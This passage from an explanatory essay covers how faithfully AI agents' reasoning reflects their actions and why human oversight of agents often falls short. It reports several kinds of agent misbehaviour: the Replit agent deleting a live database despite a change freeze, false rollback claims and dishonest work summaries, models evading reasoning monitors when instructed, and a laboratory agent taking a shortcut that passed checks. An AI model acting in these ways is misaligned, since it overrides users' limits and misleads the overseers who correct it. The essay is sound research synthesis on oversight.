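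Two details count against the conclusion that the model decides first and makes up its reasons afterwards. The team applied the push throughout the run, including while the model was writing its reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the model's state beforehand. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push when it reasoned first. On that benchmark, steering towards a call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% when the model answered directly. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, writing it should not have made the decision easier to change, so the push probably worked partly through the text.

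Mouseli and Moayedi tested the influence of the text more directly. Their agent had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching a locked one. The first message listed the locked files. A background job then occasionally flipped a lock and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The agent could always work this out from the history, but it had to keep count of the changes to each file.

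Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. Reasoning lowered the rate to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The content of the reasoning mattered. On a set of 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with an equally long row of dots barely improved on the 49% rate, and replacing it with reasoning from a different episode didn't improve on it at all. Even an accurate table of every lock only reduced the rate to 32%.

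The researchers then made pairs of histories that were identical except that a particular file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning written for the locked version, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led to a move in only 45 and 41 pairs, respectively, so the agents did almost exactly what the swapped reasoning implied, even though their prompts still contained the correct information.

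Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair, so the agents seem to have followed the reasoning's overall conclusion rather than its individual statements. When the lock's state had changed since the first message, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small and come from one developer, and agents in real use rarely receive someone else's reasoning.

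The same experiments give some evidence about plans, because some conditions kept the agent's earlier notes in the prompt. In 75 cases, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the file then became locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With the notes visible, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21. So what an agent wrote earlier can influence its actions, and an outdated plan may be worse than having no plan.

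Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when an agent settles on a choice during its reasoning. Their agent, running on the model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess among four directions. Over the last quarter, the average was 0.92. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the agent explicitly stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Someone reading the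 reasoning live would therefore have seen the agent still weighing options after its preference had settled.

Okcu and colleagues could still change the agent's choice by adding a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. This switched the agent's preference in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence switched it in 9.6% of cases. Editing the activations was much less effective. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues had far more success with steering, but they were changing a yes-or-no decision and applied the steering throughout, whereas the grid-world edits covered at most the last 12 tokens before the answer.

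### Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons

Reasoning text can influence an action and still be bad reasoning. Wang studied the text's influence and quality separately using poker, where a program can calculate a reference action for every decision. Wang also measured how often agents stated a decision and then did something else. When software searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. When the agents had to write the decision on a labelled line, the rates were 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

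Most of the apparent dishonesty came from the search method. When a player wrote that calling was possible but raising was better, the software often picked the wrong move as the player's conclusion. Any figure for how often agents contradict themselves therefore needs a description of how the researchers identified the conclusion. The low rates come from an easy test, however, since the labelled line and the action were next to each other in the same reply.

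Agents did worse at drawing the right conclusion from their own reasoning. Wang had Haiku play poker and write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), a rule for choosing and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 653 decisions that differed from the reference action and that Wang could analyse fully, 218 (33.4%) broke the stated rule even though the estimates were reasonable. For DeepSeek-Reasoner the share was 8.4%.

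Nearly all of Haiku's violations (99.5%) were too cautious. Wang attributes this to hedging, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically did cut violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the rule itself partly explains the 99.5% figure. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero and the rule demands a raise with almost any hand. That is poor strategy, and any departure from a raise is more cautious. The rule also was not really Haiku's own, since the prompt dictated its wording. Haiku may have copied out the rule because it had to and then decided by judging the strength of its hand. In that case, only the remark about marginal strength faithfully described how it decided.

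Wang and colleagues also used poker in *TriEx*. Their agents had to explain each decision before acting, in a format that software could compare with the action and with facts such as the pot odds. Before the shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with both. Afterwards, many more contained contradictions, implausible justifications or important omissions. An explanation can fit the facts without describing what caused the action, but one that contradicts the action can hardly be a good account of it.

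Using another language model to check an agent's explanations only partly solves the problem. Six models that rated the explanations in *TriEx* agreed only moderately with a rule-based check, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement). Some disagreement is natural, because the rule-based check looked only at the decision, while the models also read the explanation. But agreement was weakest in the more complex situations, where explanations were also least reliable.

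An agent can also have the right information and not act on it. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the agent "believed" it was and whether it had the key, and inferred from its past moves which positions it valued. They defined the belief-action gap as:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

In this formula, s is a possible current state, weighted by the probe's estimate, T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and g is the inferred value of that state. R is how much value the agent gave up by choosing a over the best alternative a′. On average, reasoning reduced R from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probe's accuracy in locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1% in states the probe had not trained on. Okcu and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning makes actions fit the available information better without making the agent's representation of its location more accurate.

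That may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing would get 25%. A gap calculated from such values could shrink only because the values describe the later moves better. Direct questions give firmer evidence. The researchers asked the model about its surroundings at points during its reasoning, and compared its answers before and after 682 changes in its preferred move. In only 14 cases, any of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three other examples, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute described a more serious mismatch in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), where a model often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, yet took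 it.

### How these findings can all be true

The experiments examined different points between the prompt and the action. The probes suggest that a model can lean towards an action before it writes anything, then revise this leaning while it reasons. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' tests, predictions from before the reasoning matched those from its end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could have changed some decisions. The swaps show that the conclusion in the text strongly affects the action, and the agent then nearly always does what it has just said it will do. These findings do not guarantee that the conclusion follows from the stated reasons, or that the text includes everything that influenced it.

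The flight run shows how text can be both influential and unfaithful. Suppose the agent writes that the 15:40 is the best match and then prices it. If the developer swaps in reasoning that favours the 20:15, the agent prices the 20:15, so the text affects the action. The developer then restores the original prompt, reverses the list of flights and lets the agent reason again. Now it writes that the 20:15 is the best match, and it never mentions the order of the list. The list order caused the reasoning and the reasoning caused the action, but a customer reading the text would learn only that the reasoning caused the action.

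The task also matters. A model may need little reasoning to decide whether any tool suits a request, because the answer is often obvious from the prompt. Keeping track of several changing locks takes intermediate steps, and Mouseli and Moayedi cite theoretical work showing that writing out such steps lets a model do more sequential computation before it answers. Reasoning text is therefore more likely to contain the real basis of a decision when the model can't do the task without it. The *TriEx* finding that explanations got worse in complex situations is compatible with this, because a model can depend on its reasoning and still reason badly.

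Unfaithful text can also warn of misbehaviour. OpenAI found in December 2025 that reading reasoning text catches misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at outputs alone, according to Blockchain News (2026). A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the agent's reasons, as long as the text contains some sign of misbehaviour. But this advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and includes less incriminating material in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found the model better behaved overall, so these results are mainly evidence of what monitors would miss if a model did misbehave.

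### Final reports that mislead

Most users read only the final report, and a false one can do harm even if nobody cares about the agent's reasons. According to AI Elite World's blog post *GPT-5.2 "Thinking" Architecture* (2025), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave a deception rate of 1.6% in real use, which included claims to be working in the background when no work was happening. A user who believes such a claim may wait hours for a result that isn't coming.

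Newer models appear to be better in some respects. Digital Applied (2026) cites a comparison of coding summaries from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.6%, which covers all kinds of traffic, including many tasks with nothing to hide. But Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An operator's instructions can therefore make a report misleading even when the model has the facts.

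An agent's report can also conflict with its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models and found that each sometimes refused a request in its final message after already making the forbidden tool call.

The best-known case of a misleading report comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) reports his account that it also fabricated reports and user data. Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because all versions of the database were gone, and then that "the rollback did work".

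The agent's statement about recovery was therefore false, but it isn't clear why. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. An agent that conceals an option it knows about is deceiving its user, while one that was never told about the option is guessing and should say so. The public evidence consists largely of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which don't show which happened here. The false claim also persisted after it was corrected. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* described Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes, while also quoting Replit's chief executive as saying the company had backups.

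Lemkin also pressed the agent about the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, it replied that it had "panicked", run commands without permission and destroyed all the production data. Its claims about the commands and the deletion describe events, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Nothing supports its claim that panic was the cause. A person might say "panicked" after such a mistake, so a model trained on human writing could produce the word whatever had happened inside it. The confession may have sounded more honest than the statement about rollback, but Lemkin could not tell from its tone which parts were true.

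### Hidden reasoning and the limits of looking inside

Many users cannot check a model's raw reasoning text because they cannot see it. ChatGPT has shown summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024. Developers who pay for direct access to GPT-5.2 don't get the raw text either. AI Elite World gives them a short program for estimating how much hidden reasoning they have paid for. Of the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, only Claude and DeepSeek exposed any reasoning traces. Models that anyone can download show all their reasoning text, which is one reason researchers use them for experiments like the swaps.

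Summarizing an agent's reasoning adds another step at which information can get lost. The summary might drop the one sentence that showed the agent was guessing, or turn a confused passage into a tidy argument. Companies have reasons to withhold the raw text, but when they do, the user has to trust both the reasoning and the summary.

Interpretability could supply some of what the agent's text leaves out. An operator with access to a model's activations could use a probe to detect that the model is likely to make a particular tool call before it writes anything, and pause the run if the call is dangerous. But the model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations how firmly the model had settled on a move, but editing the activations in the same place rarely changed the move.

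An agent's account is harder to trust when circumstances change. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, without letting it reason. Its answers were almost perfect if the lock had not changed since the prompt last stated its status. If the lock had changed, they were worse than guessing, because the model tended to give the old status. The researchers also replaced activations at various places in the prompt and found that the model's answer and its choice of action depended on different places. Asking a model what it believes, or probing for the answer, may therefore not reveal what its next action depends on.

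Such changes are common in long runs, where researchers have barely tested these methods. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied single decisions, and Mouseli and Moayedi's longest episodes lasted 16 turns, while a coding agent may make hundreds of calls. The grid-world agent received a complete, up-to-date map at every step and no record of its earlier moves, so it could not carry a mistake forward the way an agent that has misread a date can.

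## What human oversight requires and why it often falls short

An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong or incomplete, so someone else has to notice when a run goes badly and intervene. Companies usually provide a log and a stop button for this, but these may not be enough if the person overseeing the run is asleep, cannot understand the log or is under pressure to let the run finish.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

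Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has four things:

- **Causal power:** the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would do
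- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out
- **Fitting intentions:** the wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests

Suppose that at six in the evening, a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a company's billing software and then goes home. The developer's phone shows alerts from the agent and has a button to stop it. At two in the morning, the agent mistakes customer records for old test data and prepares to delete them.

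The button gives the developer causal power only if it stops the deletion. If the agent has already started a deletion program on the company's server, that program may keep running after the agent is stopped. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, because it only seems to let the person make a difference. Even a developer who was awake, understood the danger and wanted to prevent it could not stop the deletion.

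Even if the button works, the developer has to know when to press it. An alert that reads "Removing unused test records" gives them no reason to press it. An alert that included the date of the latest record probably would, since a bill from yesterday is unlikely to be test data. Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a response that works.

A clear alert and a working button don't help if the developer is asleep. The company could pay someone to stay up and watch, but the job can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues count both as failures of self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore emphasises giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy in doing it.

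Finally, the developer may have promised to finish the upgrade by nine o'clock. Stopping the run at two would mean missing the deadline, so the developer has a reason to hope the alert is harmless. Making the developer answer for the outcome could encourage more care, but people may also avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time.

Each failure needs its own remedy. If the company had responded to the lost records by making its alerts more detailed, that would not have helped a developer who slept through the alerts.

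A reliable agent can make several of these failures more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because attending to other things is then rational. A long period without incidents may lead to what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". For example, the developer might stop reading the alerts after a hundred nights without an incident.

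The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a crash and less knowledgeable than participants with one. This suggests that someone with only a pseudo-option may also lose the sense of understanding the situation, though the experiment's finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, not what they knew.

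Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on what the system can damage. Their definition is therefore more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for certifying that it will work.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, divides effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge covers what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and observation covers what it is doing in the current run. Control means directing how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools or data, and intervention means stepping in to fix a problem. Passi and Singh argue that the products they examined emphasise intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of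 what an agent has done. They also ask employers to give overseers enough time and authority, though their list does not include overseers' attention or motives.

One report on human oversight of agents is based on a study in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in ways that scientists would accept. The report describes three oversight practices there: auditing a run afterwards, monitoring it live and steering the agent before it starts.

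In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. The agent instead used one fly, which had a lot of data, to represent all of them. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed.

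The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another recording, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer that looked just as plausible.

Such audits take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

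For monitoring, Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues that would reveal a serious problem. In their example, an agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" when the leg is on the ground or "swing" when it is in the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A biologist can see at a glance whether the two lines alternate, as they should when a fly walks. If they don't, something must have gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

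But Ryo also described an error that this plot would miss. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the plot. A cue only protects against the errors it can reveal, so the team would need another check, such as comparing a few labels with the video. The episode is also weak evidence about live monitoring, because the team usually examined runs after they had finished.

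Steering the agent led to a debate about how much to tell it. A "minimal" prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a "maximal" prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only be assembling what the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one.

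Someone using an agent for ordinary work has a similar problem, since writing out every step takes up the time that delegating was supposed to save. Sometimes one well-chosen instruction is enough. In the flight run, "later, but home by nine, and as cheap as possible" would have settled the choice the agent made without asking. But the customer has to foresee which instruction will matter.

### What reviewers miss in the record of a run

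*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find an agent's mistakes using Magentic-UI, a research system with a web-browsing agent. Its screen shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies, so there were 28 different participants in total.

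In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve comparisons of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items, though the basket in the browser contained only two.

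Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the team tried three ways of condensing it: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. In the second study, participants used these to judge finished answers. When the answer was wrong, they judged it acceptably in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

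For the third study, the team built a new display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
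| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (x̄_new − x̄_old) / s

Here x̄_new and x̄_old are the averages for the two displays, s is the standard deviation pooled across both, and J is a correction for small samples. For the time needed to spot a wrong answer, this gives 0.97 × (230 − 271)/62, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The time saving was smaller (−0.29) across all answers, including those that participants got wrong.

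Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, an effect of 0.18. The difference was two judgements out of 48, both about right answers that participants had rejected with the original display. Participants caught no additional errors with the new display, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the original display. The estimated effect on confidence was 0.85, but this is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The estimated effect on time was −0.65, but its interval includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time.

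The design of the new display may explain the added confidence. It put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. For example, participants saw a green tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had checked the opening hours. The researchers added the ticks by hand, following the agent's record as an automatic version might.

Participants in all three studies relied on whether the agent's process seemed reasonable, and in the second study this was the most prominent reason they gave for accepting wrong answers. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Visiting the aquarium's website, looking up prices and multiplying by four visits is a reasonable way to compare tickets, but an agent can follow these steps and still invent the price for a child.

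Evidence can only separate right answers from wrong ones if it is more common with one than with the other. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 85% of its incorrect ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a reviewer should put the chance that the answer is right at

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72

The reviewer has therefore learned almost nothing, but may feel that they have checked the answer. Because language models are good at writing plausible plans, this problem may well get worse as they improve. Following the agent's steps also directs the reviewer's attention to what the agent did. One participant complained that citations force people to follow the agent's path, so they can't compare its answer with other sources.

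These results may overstate how well people would do in everyday life. Participants knew their job was to look for errors, and many used the browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't normally make that effort. But they also had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and someone checking an important purchase might take longer.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers should be better than most people at overseeing agents, because they understand the work and can often test the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used coding agents professionally, and 12 used them daily.

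The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. Some listed files the agent must never delete or wrote standing instructions for it. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned not to be "completely hands-off" after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere.

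Few of the developers watched an agent work. Those who did mostly glanced at its reasoning or looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in didn't always work either. One developer found that giving the agent better information mid-run didn't fix the problem, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this developer had the causal power to stop a run but little to correct it.

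Reviewing finished code was the most common form of oversight, and it was laborious. Developers found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and after every correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
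- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The earlier evidence shows how each shortcut can fail. An agent can depart from the plan it wrote. Tests check results, and the fly analysis would have passed such a test. Skimming led many Magentic-UI participants to accept a process that looked reasonable. The last shortcut removes oversight where the person most needs help. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

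Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and for some work they are sensible. Developers were happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype, while one developer whose code was part of a larger system read and approved every line. The researchers relied on interviews and didn't examine the code, so they can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

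Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. That may be why they saw little need for live monitoring. Agents now often complete jobs that would take a person a day or more, so developers' habits may have changed since mid-2025. For these longer jobs, reviewing every line would take more time and skipping the review would be riskier.

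### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. That person gets little practice because the machine does the routine work, yet needs more skill than before, since a failure usually calls for unusual actions.

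Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." People who control a process by hand also build up a picture of its current state, and Bainbridge reports that some came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A developer whose phone wakes them at two in the morning has no such picture. Researchers later used the term "situation awareness" for perceiving and understanding what is going on.

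Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's reasoning to agents. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Agents make costly mistakes that neither testing beforehand nor checking the output reliably catches, so people have to oversee them while they work.
2. This takes attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and skill at the task itself.
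3. Agents produce more material than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, which leads to approval fatigue and quick, automatic decisions.
4. People who rely on automation get less practice, so their skill and judgement decline.
5. Companies use approvals and similar signals to train and evaluate agents. Careless approvals could therefore reward agents for output that is easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

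They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" unless developers and employers actively support the people doing it.

The fly analysis and the Magentic-UI studies support the claims that checking outputs misses errors and that agents' records overwhelm people. These findings don't imply that a person must watch every run. If an agent has no permission to delete customer records, nobody has to watch for that. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't report a case of it. A company could break the loop by independently checking a sample of approved work and training on those results instead.

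The developer study, the laboratory report and this argument aren't fully independent. Samir Passi co-wrote all three, and the argument cites the developer study as evidence.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

The claim about declining skill matters most, because such a decline would make oversight worse over time even if the tools stayed the same. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim mainly with research on other kinds of automation. Their sources include a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris on automation and loss of situation awareness, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, and an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues.

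The colonoscopy study is the most relevant of these, because it examined whether specialists became less skilled after exposure to AI. But it was observational, so something other than AI exposure might have changed over the same period. Spotting abnormal tissue on a screen is also a different skill from working out whether an agent's code is safe.

The essay experiment found weaker brain connectivity in people who were writing with a language model. This suggests, unsurprisingly, that they were doing less of the mental work at the time. To show that these people had lost an ability, researchers would have to find that they later wrote worse without help than similar people who had never used the model.

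Several of the problems that developers describe come from unfamiliarity with the code rather than loss of skill. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled to change a font size in a program that an agent had written. This developer probably still knew how to change a font size but didn't know the program. Reading the code would fix that in an afternoon, whereas regaining a lost skill could take months of practice.

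Any decline in an overseer's skills probably comes from delegating the work rather than from overseeing it. A developer who reads every line an agent writes gets plenty of practice at reading code, though little at writing it. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep gaining experience of the process. By this reasoning, the people most at risk are those who oversee an agent that rarely needs them, and beginners who never learn the task. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors wouldn't have.

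The decline is therefore plausible but not established for people who oversee agents. If it does happen, users of coding agents could be heavily exposed, since Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can evaluate a search result at leisure, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents keep changing. Both replies are reasonable predictions, but they rest on argument rather than measurement.

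Some of the paper's remedies don't depend on proof of skill loss. An agent could ask overseers to write down their own view before it shows a recommendation, which should make them less likely to agree with whatever they see first. It could also present a finished unit of work for review instead of asking about every step. Employers could schedule breaks and shifts, and avoid assigning oversight to someone who benefits from approving the output, such as a developer facing a deadline. The paper recommends that people maintain their skills by regularly doing the task without AI. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

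Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce this problem by revealing each planted error immediately afterwards, so that overseers don't blame the agent for it. The employer would also have to make sure nobody acted on the false output before then. Researchers could also use planted errors to test whether the same people catch fewer errors after a year of working with agents.

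Most of these measures take time or make agents less pleasant to use. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They don't test their proposals on people who oversee agents, so it is hard to say which are worth these drawbacks.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners, which suggests that overseers don't simply become passive with experience. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions,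 and by 750 sessions this share rose to over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. In its view, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, concluded more cautiously from the same report that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. The data fit both descriptions, since interruptions nearly doubled but still occurred in fewer than one turn in ten.

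The increase in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who found the agent frustrating may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, so the experienced group may differ from the beginners in more than experience. The measure could also mislead, because a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long on average, they would interrupt no more often per minute than beginners.

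Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. In about 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user provided missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. The data also don't include errors that users failed to notice. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users may be responding sensibly to a better agent, or they may be starting to grow careless, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of interventions alone.

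Human supervision was also less common on harder tasks. Among developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These questions reduce the need for constant attention, but only when the model detects that something is unclear. In the flight run, for example, the agent never asked how late the customer wanted to travel.

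These figures date from when Claude Code asked users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on several plans now start in a mode that lets the agent work longer without them. New users on those plans may therefore never go through a stage of approving each action, which let earlier users see in detail what the agent did and where it went wrong.

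## What delegating to an agent does to the user's autonomy

When people stop approving an agent's steps, they hand over decisions as well as labour. Passi and Singh call this delegating discretion. A driver delegates one fixed action to an airbag, but someone who asks an agent to book a trip also lets it decide what makes a good trip. Whether this reduces the user's autonomy depends partly on what makes a decision someone's own, which philosophers disagree about.

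### Two accounts of autonomy

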